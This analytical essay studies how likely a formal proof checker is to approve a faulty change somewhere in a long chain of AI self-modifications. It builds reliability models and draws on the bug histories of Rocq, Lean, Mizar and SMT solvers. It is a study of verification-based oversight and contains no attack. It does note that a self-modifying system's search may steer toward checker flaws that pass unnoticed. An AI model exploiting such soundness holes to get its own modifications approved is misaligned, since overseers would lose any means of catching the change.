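In practice, an error rate can be close enough to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo accept that nobody can be certain a product is free of faults, even after years of clean operation. They outline how an assessor could instead use "quasi-fault-freeness", a failure probability that is zero or very near it. A checker that makes one false approval in 10^12 will almost certainly fail in an endless chain, but over a million approvals its errors add only about one in a million to the risk.

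### Separate errors on top of a shared flaw

A real checker can have both a hidden flaw and occasional random errors, for instance from hardware. Let s be the probability of a random error at each approval, and suppose that these errors are independent of each other and of the flaw. For the whole chain to be correct, it must avoid both kinds of error, so

P(at least one false approval) = 1 − (1 − s)^n × [1 − q + q(1 − r)^n].

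Setting q to zero gives the independent-trial model, and setting s to zero gives the shared-flaw model. With q = 0.1, r = 10^-3 and s = 10^-9, the risk is 10.0% after 10,000 approvals and 10.1% after a million, but it rises to 18.6% after 100 million and 67% after a billion. So q is no longer a ceiling on the risk. The risk stays near q from when a flawed checker has almost certainly made a mistake until random errors start to add up.

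This is a good way to read Scrivens's contrast between classifiers and proof-based checkers. A classifier that accepts some unsafe changes at a steady rate has a positive s from the start. For the proof-based checker, s is close to zero, and the risk lies mainly in q, the probability that its assumptions or code are wrong. Which checker has the lower total risk depends on q and the length of the chain. If q is 10%, the flaw has a trigger rate of 10^-3, and the chain is longer than a few approvals, a classifier with an s of 10^-6 has the lower risk for about the first 100,000 approvals.

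### What if the flaw certainly exists?

Suppose that someone publishes a proof of False that a certain checker version accepts. For that version, q is now 1. If r is known and the proposals are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − r)^n,

which is the independent-trial model with p = r. With r = 10^-3, a system that goes on using the unrepaired checker has a 63% risk over its next 1,000 approvals, and there is no longer a useful ceiling.

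This need not contradict the LessWrong reply, even though the approvals still come from the same faulty code. A typical proof checker is deterministic, so it makes mistakes on a fixed set of inputs, and r is the chance that an approved proposal belongs to that set. If each proposal is a separate random draw and we know r, the mistakes are independent, like tosses of a coin with a known bias. Sharing code makes approvals dependent only for someone who doesn't know whether the code has a flaw or how often the flaw takes effect.

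The models can therefore differ because we are uncertain about the flaw or because the proposals are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. In a chain of self-modifications, each proposal comes from a system that earlier approvals have shaped, so the assumption of random draws is doubtful. If one candidate passes because it uses a faulty rule in the checker, its successors may well use the same rule.

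The Klotz model is a simple way to include such clusters, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) applies it to software testing. Its two parameters are the overall probability of failure, x, and the probability of failure immediately after another failure, λ. The trials are independent if λ equals x, and failures tend to occur in runs if λ is larger.

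Suppose x is 10^-3 and λ is 0.9, so that failures come in runs of ten on average. The average number of failures is the same as for independent trials, but the risk of at least one in 1,000 approvals is 9.6% instead of 63%. The risk still reaches 63% after 10,000 approvals, so clustering alone delays the first failure but does not keep the risk below some limit short of 100%.

Salako and Muhammad warn that software failures are often correlated and that even small departures from independence can considerably change a cautious assessment. In the extreme case, if a system submits the same proof 1,000 times to a checker that always gives the same answer to the same input, the 1,000 results amount to only one trial.

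### Is a shared flaw a one-time exposure?

In the shared-flaw model, the risk is a one-time exposure, taken when the designers write the checker, only in the sense that a longer chain of approvals never raises it above q.

But the system doesn't incur all of that risk at the first step. The probability that the first false approval comes exactly at step n is

q × r × (1 − r)^(n−1).

With q = 0.1 and r = 10^-3, the risk is 0.01% after the first approval, a thousandth of its 10% ceiling. It reaches 90% of that ceiling after about 2,300 approvals and 99% after about 4,600. If r were 10^-6, reaching those levels would take about a thousand times as many approvals. A flaw present in the checker from the start may therefore do its damage very late.

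The exposure is truly one-time only when r is 1, meaning the flaw takes effect at the first opportunity. Bertolino and Strigini give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system, which had a defect that was certain to cause the loss of the mission. They also mention a bug in the first Space Shuttle software that could cause a synchronization error at start-up with a probability of more than one in 100. At exactly one in 100, such a bug would have an even chance of staying hidden through 69 start-ups.

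Later decisions can therefore still reduce the risk, which would be impossible if all of it came at the first step. Ending the example chain after 100 approvals instead of 10,000 cuts the risk from 10% to 0.95%, although ending it after 10,000 instead of a million makes almost no difference. Repairing the flaw before it takes effect also helps. If people outside the system have a one-in-1,000 chance of repairing the flaw after each approval, equal to the trigger rate, the lifetime risk falls from 10% to about 5%.

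For the same reason, a ceiling may not be enough to satisfy a regulator. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine aircraft software with a 90% chance of having no dangerous faults and, if it has them, a 1% chance of catastrophic failure on each flight. They argue that the 90% figure could by itself meet the official requirement that such failures not be "anticipated to occur" in the life of an aircraft type, but that most people would probably find the remaining risk unacceptable. After 100 flights, that risk would be 6.3%. They would also ask for evidence that even faulty software rarely fails. If that evidence showed that r was at most 10^-5 per flight, the risk over the same 100 flights would be about 0.01%, with the ceiling still at 10%.

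## What does a long run without visible failure show?

Suppose a chain has made 10,000 approvals, all of them correct. In the independent-trial model with a known p, this record gives no information about the next approval. If p is 10^-4, the next approval has a 0.01% chance of being false, just as the first one did. In the shared-flaw model, the same record is evidence that the checker has no flaw, because a flawed checker would have been less likely to produce it.

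Bayes' rule measures how strong this evidence is. A run of t correct approvals can come about in two ways. Either the checker has no flaw, which has probability 1 − q and makes a clean run certain, or it has a flaw that none of the t approvals set off, which has probability q(1 − r)^t. The updated probability of a flaw, q', is the second number divided by the sum of both:

q' = q(1 − r)^t / [1 − q + q(1 − r)^t].

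Each correct approval multiplies the odds of a flaw, q/(1 − q), by 1 − r. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, derive the same formula for a program that has passed t tests. The table shows q' for a checker that starts with q = 0.1.

| Trigger rate (r) | After 1,000 correct approvals | After 10,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
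| 10^-3 | 3.9% | 0.0005% | almost 0 |
| 10^-4 | 9.1% | 3.9% | 0.0005% |
| 10^-5 | 9.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| 10^-6 | 9.99% | 9.9% | 9.1% |

A clean run rules out only flaws that trigger often. If a flaw takes effect once in a million approvals, a flawed checker has a 99% chance of getting through its first 10,000 approvals without a mistake, so a clean record of that length hardly distinguishes a flawed checker from a sound one.

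### Learning when the trigger rate is unknown

Engineers can't measure how often an undiscovered flaw is triggered. They sometimes plant artificial faults in a program to see how quickly tests reveal them, but Bertolino and Strigini doubt that this works for small, very well-made programs, because it is hard to imagine what the few remaining faults are like.

Real faults also differ greatly in how often they take effect. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) mention data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Suppose the trigger rate could lie anywhere between 10^-8 and 10^-2, with each factor of ten equally likely. Then 10,000 correct approvals lower the probability of a flaw from 10% to 6.5%, and a million lower it only to 3.1%.

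A seemingly more pessimistic assumption about how often a flawed checker fails can make a run without visible failure much more reassuring. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against assuming that the failure rate of faulty software is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Under that assumption, a flawed checker would get half its approvals wrong on average, so its errors would show up almost immediately. Ten correct approvals would then be enough to lower the probability of a flaw from 10% to 1%.

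The starting value q matters just as much. Bertolino and Strigini imagine 10,000 programs, of which 200 are free of faults, and a series of tests that a faulty program has a 5% chance of passing. About 490 of the 9,800 faulty programs pass, so only 200 of the 690 programs that pass, or 29%, are fault-free. Some researchers would still say that a program that passes is fault-free with "95% confidence".

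### The worst trigger rate

A flaw with a high trigger rate would probably have shown itself by now, and one with a very low rate is unlikely to matter at the next approval. The danger is greatest somewhere in between. If the checker has a flaw, the probability of t correct approvals followed by a false one is

r(1 − r)^t.

The derivative of this expression with respect to r is (1 − r)^(t−1) × [1 − (t + 1)r], which is zero at r = 1/(t + 1). The largest possible value is therefore just under

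1/(et),

where e is about 2.718. For t = 10,000 it is 3.7 × 10^-5. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived this bound for software that runs continuously, and Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, proved it for separate tests. It requires no estimate of r. With N flaws, the bound is at most N times as high.

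If the checker has a flaw with probability 0.1, the bound falls to 3.7 × 10^-6. This is the probability, judged before the chain begins, that the first false approval will come right after 10,000 correct ones. Someone who has already seen the 10,000 correct approvals must divide by the probability of such a run, which is at least 1 − q. The risk at the next approval is then at most

q / [(1 − q)et],

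or 4.1 × 10^-6.

This second bound is useless if the flaw certainly exists, because 1 − q is then zero. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound still works for software that certainly has faults, because it averages over all the runs that might have happened. In their model, engineers repair a fault as soon as it causes a failure, so the fault is already gone in many of those runs.

They compared the bound with records of real software. In an experiment with three programs that contained 31 distinct faults, most of the times between failures were longer than the bound required. One was far shorter because of a fault that an earlier repair had introduced. For a telephone switching system, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the guaranteed minimum.

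### How far ahead a clean record helps

The 1/(et) bound covers only the next approval, but a chain may have millions more. Strigini and Povyakalo calculate the lowest chance of surviving any given number of further uses. Their method needs only the initial probability that the software has no faults and the length of its clean record. They prove that the worst case is always a shared-flaw model with a single trigger rate, then find the rate that gives the worst forecast. For q = 0.1, the method gives these results.

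| Further approvals, compared with the clean record | Highest risk of a false approval |
|---|---|
| A tenth as many | 0.4% |
| As many | 2.6% |
| Ten times as many | 7.3% |
| A hundred times as many | 9.5% |

Over a much longer future run, the worst case returns to the original ceiling of 10%. So a clean record of 10,000 approvals is good evidence about the next 10,000 but very weak evidence about the next million.

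Littlewood and Strigini reach a much gloomier conclusion for an assessor who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and gives no special weight to the possibility that it is zero. After t_0 hours without a failure, they put the chance of surviving another t hours at

t_0 / (t_0 + t).

If engineers have no strong belief in the software before testing, a run without failure gives them grounds to expect only an even chance that it will last as long again. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, they would have to test it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The alternative is to start with a strong belief in the software. In one example, an assessor who wants an even chance that the software will survive a million hours, but can test it for only a thousand, must believe almost from the start that it has that chance.

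By this formula, a chain with 10,000 correct approvals has a 50% risk over the next 10,000, compared with at most 2.6% in the table above. The record is the same in both cases, but the risks differ because the table's assessor gave a 90% probability, before the chain began, that the checker was flawless.

A probability that high is hard to justify from experience. If a development method has succeeded in all of its first n projects, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2), again assuming no other knowledge. A team would therefore need eight flawless checkers in a row to claim a 90% chance that the ninth will be flawless. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this formula optimistic, because a new project may differ from the earlier ones in ways that matter. Nearly two decades later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complained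 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property of a program turns out to be false.

### "Possibly perfect" software

A high starting probability is most plausible for a very simple program. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) call software "possibly perfect" if it may never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. They distinguish perfection from correctness, which means meeting all the detailed requirements. If false approvals are the only critical failures, a checker that rejects some valid proofs is incorrect but can still be perfect.

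The idea grew out of work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that the software had no faults. Instead, the system was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The backup system was far simpler and used no software, and a claim of perfection might have been possible for it. Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability of imperfection between 10^-2 and 10^-4 credible for simple software that engineers have analyzed thoroughly.

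They also cite Littlewood and Povyakalo's result that a growing record without failures should lead assessors to believe that the software is perfect, rather than that it fails extremely rarely. But this shift can be very slow, as the example with trigger rates between 10^-8 and 10^-2 shows.

One false approval reverses the confidence gained from a long run of correct ones, because it proves that the checker has a flaw. With q = 0.1 and r = 10^-3, the chance that the next approval is false is only 5 × 10^-9 after 10,000 correct approvals. If that approval is false, the chance for the one after it rises to 10^-3, 200,000 times as high. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this fragility as realistic. When a product with a reputation for having no design faults fails, its makers normally withdraw it and look for the fault, and the repaired version is a new product that needs a new assessment.

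### False approvals are silent

The calculations so far apply only if someone knows that the t approvals were correct. The system can't count its own failures without an outside test, because its log records a false approval the same way as a true one. A sound checker and a flawed one are equally likely to produce a log of 10,000 acceptances and no errors, so Bayes' rule leaves the probability of a flaw at 10%.

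False approvals do sometimes become visible. The Lean flaw of July 2026 became known after someone used it to "disprove" a famous conjecture, which was bound to attract attention. A false proof that a new subroutine is 2% faster would probably go unnoticed. A harmful modification may eventually make the system perform worse, but perhaps only after thousands of further changes, when the cause is hard to trace.

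Suppose an outside test catches each false approval with probability c, which Bertolino and Strigini call the coverage of the "oracle", the person or program that judges whether a result is right. A flawed checker then causes an alarm with probability cr at each approval, so cr replaces r in the formula for q'. With r = 10^-3 and perfect detection, 10,000 approvals without an alarm would lower the probability that the checker is flawed to 0.0005%. If the test catches only 1% of false approvals, the probability is still 9.1%. A flawed checker would by then have made about ten false approvals, so there is a 9.1% chance that the apparently clean chain already contains some.

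Poor detection weakens the worst-case bound in the same way, raising it from 1/(et) to about 1/(cet), where c is the coverage. With 1% coverage, the bound is a hundred times as high, and with no outside test there is no bound. Bishop and Bloomfield similarly find that the bound is d times as high when a fault must cause d failures before engineers can identify it.

A longer test doesn't solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini note that faster, cheaper computers have made very long tests feasible, so the main doubt is now often whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted. One partial remedy is to give the checker proofs that are known to be invalid, because any acceptance is then a visible failure. These proofs don't need to resemble the system's normal proposals, since, as Bertolino and Strigini point out, someone trying to show that a program has no faults can choose the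 inputs most likely to expose them. If a flaw has a trigger rate of 10^-6 in normal use but 10^-3 in such tests, then 10,000 tests provide as much evidence about it as ten million normal approvals would if every failure were detected.

### Future proposals may be different

Even if an outside test catches every false approval, the record covers only past proposals. The 1/(et) bound and the longer forecasts both assume that the trigger rate will stay the same for future proposals.

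For example, suppose a flaw, if present, has a trigger rate of 10^-6 per approval during the first 10,000 approvals. The system then starts to write a new kind of proof, and the rate rises to 10^-2. After the clean run, the probability that the flaw exists is still 9.9%, so the risk of triggering it in the next 100 approvals is 6.3%. If the proposals had not changed, that risk would have been 0.001%.

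Bishop calculates how a change in use affects a small program with a shared section and two branches, each ten lines long. Testers send 99% of the runs through one branch and 1% through the other, but users later need both equally often. If every line is equally likely to contain a fault, and a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its line runs, the bound becomes 17 times as high. Almost all of the increase comes from the branch that the testers neglected. Something similar may have happened with the telephone switching system, which suddenly became less reliable after about 0.1 years of use. Bishop suggests that this may have been when it moved from field trials to full operation.

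Bishop and Bloomfield reply that such changes matter less in the long run. If a program keeps returning to the same few kinds of use, the average rates settle, and the bound applies again once the program has spent enough time on each kind. This is reasonable for a telephone exchange, but a self-modifying system may never return to its earlier kinds of proposals, and its search for acceptable changes may even lead it towards the flaw.

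When the proposals change, the original ceiling q can still hold, but the reduction from q to q' may not. If the earlier proposals could never have triggered a particular flaw, their success is no evidence that the flaw is absent, and the risk from it is as high after a million correct approvals as it was before the first.

Testers can reduce this problem by running rarely used code more often than normal use would. In Bishop's example, dividing the runs equally between the two branches would have prevented any later change in use from raising the bound. He shows that the same approach works for more complicated branching programs if each branch's share of the runs is proportional to the amount of code it leads to. Loops and shared subroutines usually make an exact balance impossible. For a proof checker, this approach would mean testing unusual kinds of definition as heavily as common ones.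 The Lean flaw of July 2026 affected only one kind of data-type definition, so a system that never used that kind could have built up a perfect record of any length without exposing the flaw.

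## What do the bug records of real proof checkers show?

The calculations so far assumed values for the chance that a checker has a flaw and for how often the flaw takes effect. The bug records of real proof checkers give some idea of what those values might be and which model fits better.

The proof assistant Rocq, named Coq until March 2025, has an unusually detailed bug record. Its developers keep a file of critical bugs found since version 8.0, released in 2004. Debian's *critical-bugs.md* is the copy for version 8.20, from 2024. Most entries give the faulty component, when the bug entered the code, the affected releases, the fix, and who found it. A risk field gives the developers' judgment of how likely someone is to trigger the bug by accident.

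The file lists 49 repaired bugs, six unrepaired ones, and one that the developers think nobody could exploit. The total is 55 if we leave out that one and count each heading as one bug.

| Part of the system | Repaired | Unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of expressions | 19 | 2 |
| Universe levels | 7 | 0 |
| Basic typing rules, including the termination check | 6 | 0 |
| Axioms in the standard library | 6 | 0 |
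| Module system | 5 | 2 |
| Primitive projections (a way to access the fields of a record) | 3 | 0 |
| Other | 3 | 2 |

Rocq treats two expressions as equal if they compute to the same result, so checking a proof can require evaluating expressions. Rocq has a basic evaluator and two faster ones, a virtual machine and a compiler to native code. A reply in the forum thread *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* points out that both fast evaluators belong to the trusted kernel. Some of their bugs were very simple. The virtual machine could confuse two constructors (the basic cases of a data type) if the type had more than 256 of them. The native compiler gave the names α and \_\_U03b1\_ the same translation, which was enough to make True and False look identical.

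Universe levels exist because a type of all types leads to a contradiction. Rocq gives each type a level and collects constraints on the levels, so a lost constraint can make that contradiction possible again. The termination check, or guard condition, is meant to reject functions that could call themselves forever, because such a function could be declared to return a proof of False without ever producing one.

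Almost all these bugs are errors in the code, not in the logic. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021) reports that nobody had found an inconsistency in the rules Coq had implemented over 30 years, but that bugs in the implementation let Coq accept a proof of False at least once a year. The 55 entries average nearly three a year, which is higher partly because some entries have no known proof of False.

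Only six of the 49 repairs date from before 2014. Since then, Rocq has gained many features and more people have looked for bugs. The early record is also patchy, with some of it written from memory, so the code probably didn't get worse by as much as the sevenfold increase in repairs suggests.

### How long the bugs lasted

Eight entries give calendar dates for both the introduction and the first repair.

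| Bug | Introduced | Repaired | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records became recursive without an updated termination check | September 2014 | March 2016 | 1.5 |
| Termination check missed some arguments of primitive projections | May 2014 | July 2016 | 2.2 |
| Axiom about real numbers conflicted with a rule of the logic | June 2002 | October 2004 | 2.4 |
| Two basic kinds of type became interchangeable | May 2008 | September 2010 | 2.4 |
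| Two parameters shared a universe level | May 2006 | October 2011 | 5.4 |
| Error in the allowed elimination principles | May 2006 | January 2014 | 7.7 |
| Missing constraints in template polymorphism | May 2006 | August 2019 | 13.2 |
| Further missing constraints in template polymorphism | May 2006 | November 2019 | 13.5 |

The last four all go back to a single change, made on 23 May 2006. It introduced template polymorphism, which lets one definition, such as that of a list, work at several universe levels. The developers repaired one consequence in 2011 and another in 2014. In August 2019 they made a more general repair, and three months later they had to close a gap that it had left. (The elimination principles in the 2014 repair are the rules for what one may conclude by considering each case of a data type.)

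Another error, in the termination check, was probably introduced in version 5.10, released in the mid-1990s. Bruno Barras fixed it on 2 December 2008, more than a decade later.

Other bugs were fixed by the next point release. Coq 8.13.0 had a buffer overflow in floating-point operations, which 8.13.1 fixed. The announcement *Coq 8.19.1* describes a fix for an inconsistency that the main program had only in 8.19.0. Entries like these usually give version numbers instead of dates, so the table above makes the typical bug look longer-lived than it was. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a bug introduced in 2019 that takes 13 years to find won't appear in any list before 2032.

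A repair does not always end the problem. In October 2014, Rocq's developers tightened the termination check because it contradicted propositional extensionality, a common axiom under which equivalent statements are equal. The conflict had existed since version 6.1, in the 1990s. According to Rocq's changelog, version 9.1 repaired the check in 2025 because the check was again inconsistent with that axiom.

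Users of an old version may also wait much longer for a fix than the table suggests. The developers fixed an evaluation bug in the main code in May 2008 but didn't apply the fix to the 8.0 branch until November 2016.

### How far trigger rates differ

The risk field is the closest thing in the record to an estimate of r, the trigger rate. It uses words instead of numbers, but the risks it describes vary widely. The developers judged one flaw in the basic evaluator "unrealistic to be exploited by chance". At the other extreme, versions 8.10.0 to 8.10.2 multiplied integers incorrectly on 32-bit machines, so any computation there with BigN, a library for large numbers, could go wrong.

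Sorting the 55 entries by this field gives four groups.

| Developers' assessment | Entries |
|---|---|
| Low or unlikely, or needs a plugin, a crafted file or a rare construction | 21 |
| Moderate, or possible by mistake | 9 |
| Little or no risk without a certain feature or platform, but a real risk with it | 11 |
| No assessment | 14 |

A bug that lasts for years is not necessarily hard to trigger. The template polymorphism bug lasted 13 years despite a "moderate risk to be activated by chance". A bug in the native compiler compared the wrong parts of two function types, and the developers call its effect "systematic". It still lasted from version 8.5 to 8.16.0, perhaps because users can build Rocq without that compiler.

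The 11 entries in the third group don't fit a single value of r well. For example, version 8.13.0 could execute arbitrary code when the virtual machine evaluated certain operations on primitive arrays. The developers said there was no risk for people who don't use such operations and a "systematic" risk for those who do.

The number of chains a flaw damages depends on how its triggers are spread across systems, as well as on their average rate. Suppose 100 systems each make 1,000 approvals, and a flaw causes a false approval whenever a proof uses a certain feature, which 1% of all proofs do. If every system uses the feature at random in 1% of its proofs, nearly all 100 chains will contain a false approval. If one system uses it in every proof and the other 99 never do, only that system's chain will.

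A release can also have many flaws at once. If they have trigger rates r_1, r_2 and so on, and take effect independently, the risk over n approvals is about

1 − e^(−n(r_1 + r_2 + …)).

The largest rate usually dominates this sum. Twenty flaws, each with a rate of 10^-9, add only 0.2% to the contribution of one flaw with a rate of 10^-5. The number of bugs is therefore a poor measure of risk unless we also know how easily the worst one takes effect.

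### New features bring new bugs

At least 24 of the 55 entries belong to five additions to the system. These include four entries for template polymorphism, three for universe polymorphism (a more general way to reuse definitions across levels), three for primitive projections, and two for SProp, a kind of statement whose proofs all count as equal.

The other 12 involve primitive types, which let proofs use the computer's own integers, floating-point numbers and arrays instead of slow logical versions. Four date from version 8.10, four from 8.11 and four from 8.13. One never reached a stable release, and another affects only a separate checking program. The rest include wrong arithmetic, memory errors, and library axioms that didn't match what the code computed.

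Carneiro reports that the Lean 3 kernel had no recorded soundness bugs in its entire release history. The developers of Lean 4 kept most of that kernel but extended it for speed with large-number arithmetic, nested data types and primitive projections, and introduced some soundness bugs in the process.

A feature's age alone is not much protection against bugs, though. A contributor to the forum thread *What do you think of axioms?* noted that developers found two critical bugs in primitive projections soon after the feature arrived, while template polymorphism still had a known bug after many years because nobody had understood the feature well. The contributor correctly expected the termination check to be another old part with undiscovered bugs.

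### Do the approvals of one version share its flaws?

Most bugs on the list, such as missing constraints, affect the same proof in the same way every time, as the shared-flaw model assumes.

At least eight entries are exceptions, involving memory corruption or the garbage collector, which frees unused memory while a program runs. The result of such a bug can depend on what is in memory at the time. *Coq 8.19.1* also mentions a rare memory corruption in the virtual machine, which was more likely with one version of the OCaml language. That bug isn't on the list for 8.20. These errors are closer to independent trials, although they still come from a shared fault in the code and often crash the program instead of approving anything.

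All approvals made by the same version of a checker share its flaws, but a given flaw may affect only a few of those approvals. When a bug is found in the floating-point code, for instance, someone has to find out which earlier proofs used that code.

### Does any release escape the list?

Every stable release from 8.0 to 8.20 has at least one listed bug. Two of the unfixed memory bugs affect every version since 8.1, and version 8.0 had several other bugs, including the old error in the termination check. In hindsight, q was 1 for all of these releases, so the ceiling would have given no protection.

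This standard is harsh because it counts bugs that hardly anyone could trigger by accident. A more useful count leaves out bugs that need plugins, crafted files, unusual settings or particular optional features, and any that the developers considered unlikely or didn't assess. The table applies this narrower count to the 21 release series from 8.0 to 8.20. A series counts as affected if any of its stable releases had one of the remaining bugs, and a bug of unknown age counts only from the first release its entry names.

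| Bugs counted | Number of bugs | Affected series |
|---|---|---|
| All | 55 | 21 of 21 |
| Moderate risk or possible by mistake in ordinary use | 7 | 19 of 21 |
| The same, but outside the two fast evaluators | 5 | 13 of 21 |

The share of affected series falls from 100% to 90% and then to 62%. Successive versions inherit most of their code, so these figures should not be read as estimates of q from 21 separate checkers. Two bugs in the virtual machine are enough to produce the whole second row. One affected versions 8.1 to 8.12, and the other 8.10 to 8.19.

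Version 8.20 is absent from the second and third counts mainly because it was new when the developers wrote the list. At that time, 8.10.0 had 16 known bugs and 8.20.0 had five, excluding those in the separate checking program. Bugs found since then have reduced the difference. The September 2025 announcement of version 9.1 (Rocq, 2025) lists first, among the main changes, fixes for errors in the termination check that had led to inconsistencies. The changelog records five inconsistencies fixed in that version, four in the termination check and one in the module system.

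VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint*, an advisory from a security company, describes a bug introduced in version 8.20. The termination check looked only at functions that call themselves when deciding whether a parameter stays the same during recursion. If two functions called each other instead, it treated every parameter as unchanged, even one that grew with each call. Rocq (2026) released the repaired version, 9.2.0, on 30 March, about a year and a half after 8.20.

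VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* describes another hole in the termination check, which was still present in version 9.2.0. Databases often list such bugs as affecting every earlier version, which may overstate their age. In OSV's *CVE-2026-72704*, for instance, the range of affected versions starts at zero because the commit that introduced the bug is unknown. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72705 rocq* (2026) shows that Fedora, a version of Linux, closed its report of one such inconsistency in October by updating to Rocq 9.3.0. It is too early to tell whether 9.3.0 will be the first version without such bugs.

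Lean 3 is a better candidate for an exception, since nobody reported a soundness bug in its kernel. But that could mean that q was zero or that nobody found the flaw before most users moved to Lean 4.

### Would an ordinary user trigger one?

Some people who rely on Rocq think honest use very rarely triggers its bugs. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) argues this for CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof in Coq, as Rocq was then called. For a Coq bug to have let an error into the compiler, CompCert's developers would have had to exploit the bug by mistake. The faulty code would also have had to look innocent to readers, and the resulting error to be rare enough to survive testing. The paper considers this combination highly unlikely, even though it accepts that people had found about one critical bug in Coq each year.

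This argument is strong for a finished compiler that many people have read and tested. It is much weaker for a modification that nobody outside the system examines, because two of the three obstacles are missing. It also assumes that the developers were not trying to exploit a bug.

People sometimes run into checker bugs by accident. MetaRocq is a project that describes Rocq's logic inside Rocq, and its release note *v1.4 9.0.1* includes a change to "fix the proof using a hole in the guard checker". Experts on the checker had written a proof that passed because of this flaw. The theorem could still have been true even though the proof was invalid. In another case, Enrico Tassi ran Rocq's separate checker on Mathematical Components, a large existing library, and discovered that Rocq was failing to store some universe constraints.

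So the trigger rate in ordinary use is above zero, but we can't estimate it from the record because nobody knows how many proofs Rocq has checked. Two accidents would be alarming if it had checked ten thousand proofs, but not if it had checked ten billion.

The number of discoveries per year is no substitute, because it also depends on how hard people look. Four of Rocq's developers, Gaëtan Gilbert, Pierre-Marie Pédrot, Maxime Dénès and Guillaume Melquiond, are listed as finders in 36 of the 55 entries. They know where the code is fragile and can write strange definitions to test it. A program searching for any proof that passes might write such a definition within a day, even if a typical user might never write one.

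The list also can't include bugs that nobody has found, though there are sometimes strong hints of them. OCaml's *rocq-runtime* documentation of Rocq's kernel code warns that the kernel is lenient about certain names and that "there are soundness bugs lurking in the module system". VulnCheck notes that the developers still list a related weakness as unrepaired. This weakness lets a proof built with universe checking switched off appear to rest on no extra assumptions.

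Close inspection can reveal bugs in a proof checker that has few on record, as happened with Mizar, another checker with a long history. Its source code was not public. *Reimplementing Mizar in Rust* (2023) describes how going through the code line by line to rewrite it exposed four ways to prove False, which Mizar's developers then fixed. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) reports that AI models also helped find several soundness bugs in Lean in 2026.

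Ordinary bug-hunting tools may miss false approvals because they look like correct ones. *Rust's Type Checker Implementation Is Unsound* (2026) examines the part of the Rust compiler that should reject unsafe programs. An earlier study had collected 301 bugs in the compiler, including 22 soundness bugs. Existing testing tools had revealed crashes but no soundness bugs.

### What SMT solvers add

Unlike Rocq's bug record, the record for SMT solvers includes a known number of tests. SMT solvers are programs that automatically decide whether any values of the variables make a logical formula true. To verify a program, an engineer writes a formula that describes a failure and asks the solver for a solution. An answer of "unsatisfiable" means that the failure is impossible, so a wrong "unsatisfiable" is a false approval, while a wrong "satisfiable" is usually a false alarm.

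The company TBTL met a false approval of this kind while testing its own verification tool, as it explains in TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver*. The bug can be reduced to the equation

2w_0 + w_1 = 4,

where w_0 and w_1 can be any numbers in a very large finite field. One solution is w_0 = 2 and w_1 = 0. But the solver cvc5 handled the left side as a two-digit binary number, which can't exceed 3, and answered "unsatisfiable". It had compared the total with the limit before checking that both variables were restricted to 0 and 1. The repair, merged in February 2026, moved six lines of code. Before that, any verification tool that used this part of cvc5 could have declared a faulty program safe.

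Researchers have found many more bugs by generating formulas automatically and comparing the answers of two solvers. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) describes OpFuzz, a tool that swaps one operator in an existing formula for another, such as "less than" for "greater than". In a year of testing the solvers Z3 and CVC4, OpFuzz found 819 confirmed bugs, 184 of them soundness bugs. The study counts any disagreement about whether a formula is satisfiable as a soundness bug, so some of the 184 were false alarms.

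That is more than three times as many soundness bugs in one year as Rocq's developers listed in 20. Part of the difference probably comes from Z3's size, since it has over 436,000 lines of code and no small kernel that checks its answers. Part of it also comes from how intensive the search for bugs was, so the comparison doesn't show that solvers are dozens of times less reliable in use.

Most of the confirmed bugs, 489 of 819, needed no unusual settings, and few needed complicated formulas. After the researchers removed everything that wasn't needed to trigger the bug, 90% of the formulas were under 600 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph.

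The study also raises a problem for testing each part of a program in proportion to its amount of code. A set of 1,000 original formulas ran 33.2% of the lines in Z3 and 28.5% of those in CVC4. Adding the altered versions raised these figures only to 33.5% and 28.8%. If altered formulas can find hundreds of bugs while running almost the same lines, many of the bugs must be in code that ordinary formulas regularly run. These bugs take effect only when the code meets an unusual combination of values.

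A later study, *Once4All* (2025), allows a rough calculation of r. It used a language model to write programs that generate test formulas for Z3 and cvc5. Of about ten million formulas, 727 triggered a bug of some kind, and the distinct bugs included four soundness bugs. Between four and 727 formulas therefore triggered a soundness bug, which puts the trigger rate in these tests between 4 × 10^-7 and 7.3 × 10^-5. If a checker had the same rate in use, the risk of at least one wrong answer would reach 50% after 9,500 to 1.7 million approvals.

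The range is wide, and it applies to tests designed to trigger bugs. Every starting formula had exposed bugs in the past, although the researchers removed any that still did. They also tested the newest development code, and most of the bugs they found had never reached a release. However, three bugs in Z3 had gone unnoticed for more than six years.

Ordinary use could still produce errors at a far lower trigger rate, because solvers answer so many queries. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) cites Neha Rungta's invited paper *A billion SMT queries a day*. At that volume, a trigger rate of one in a billion would mean about one wrong answer a day.

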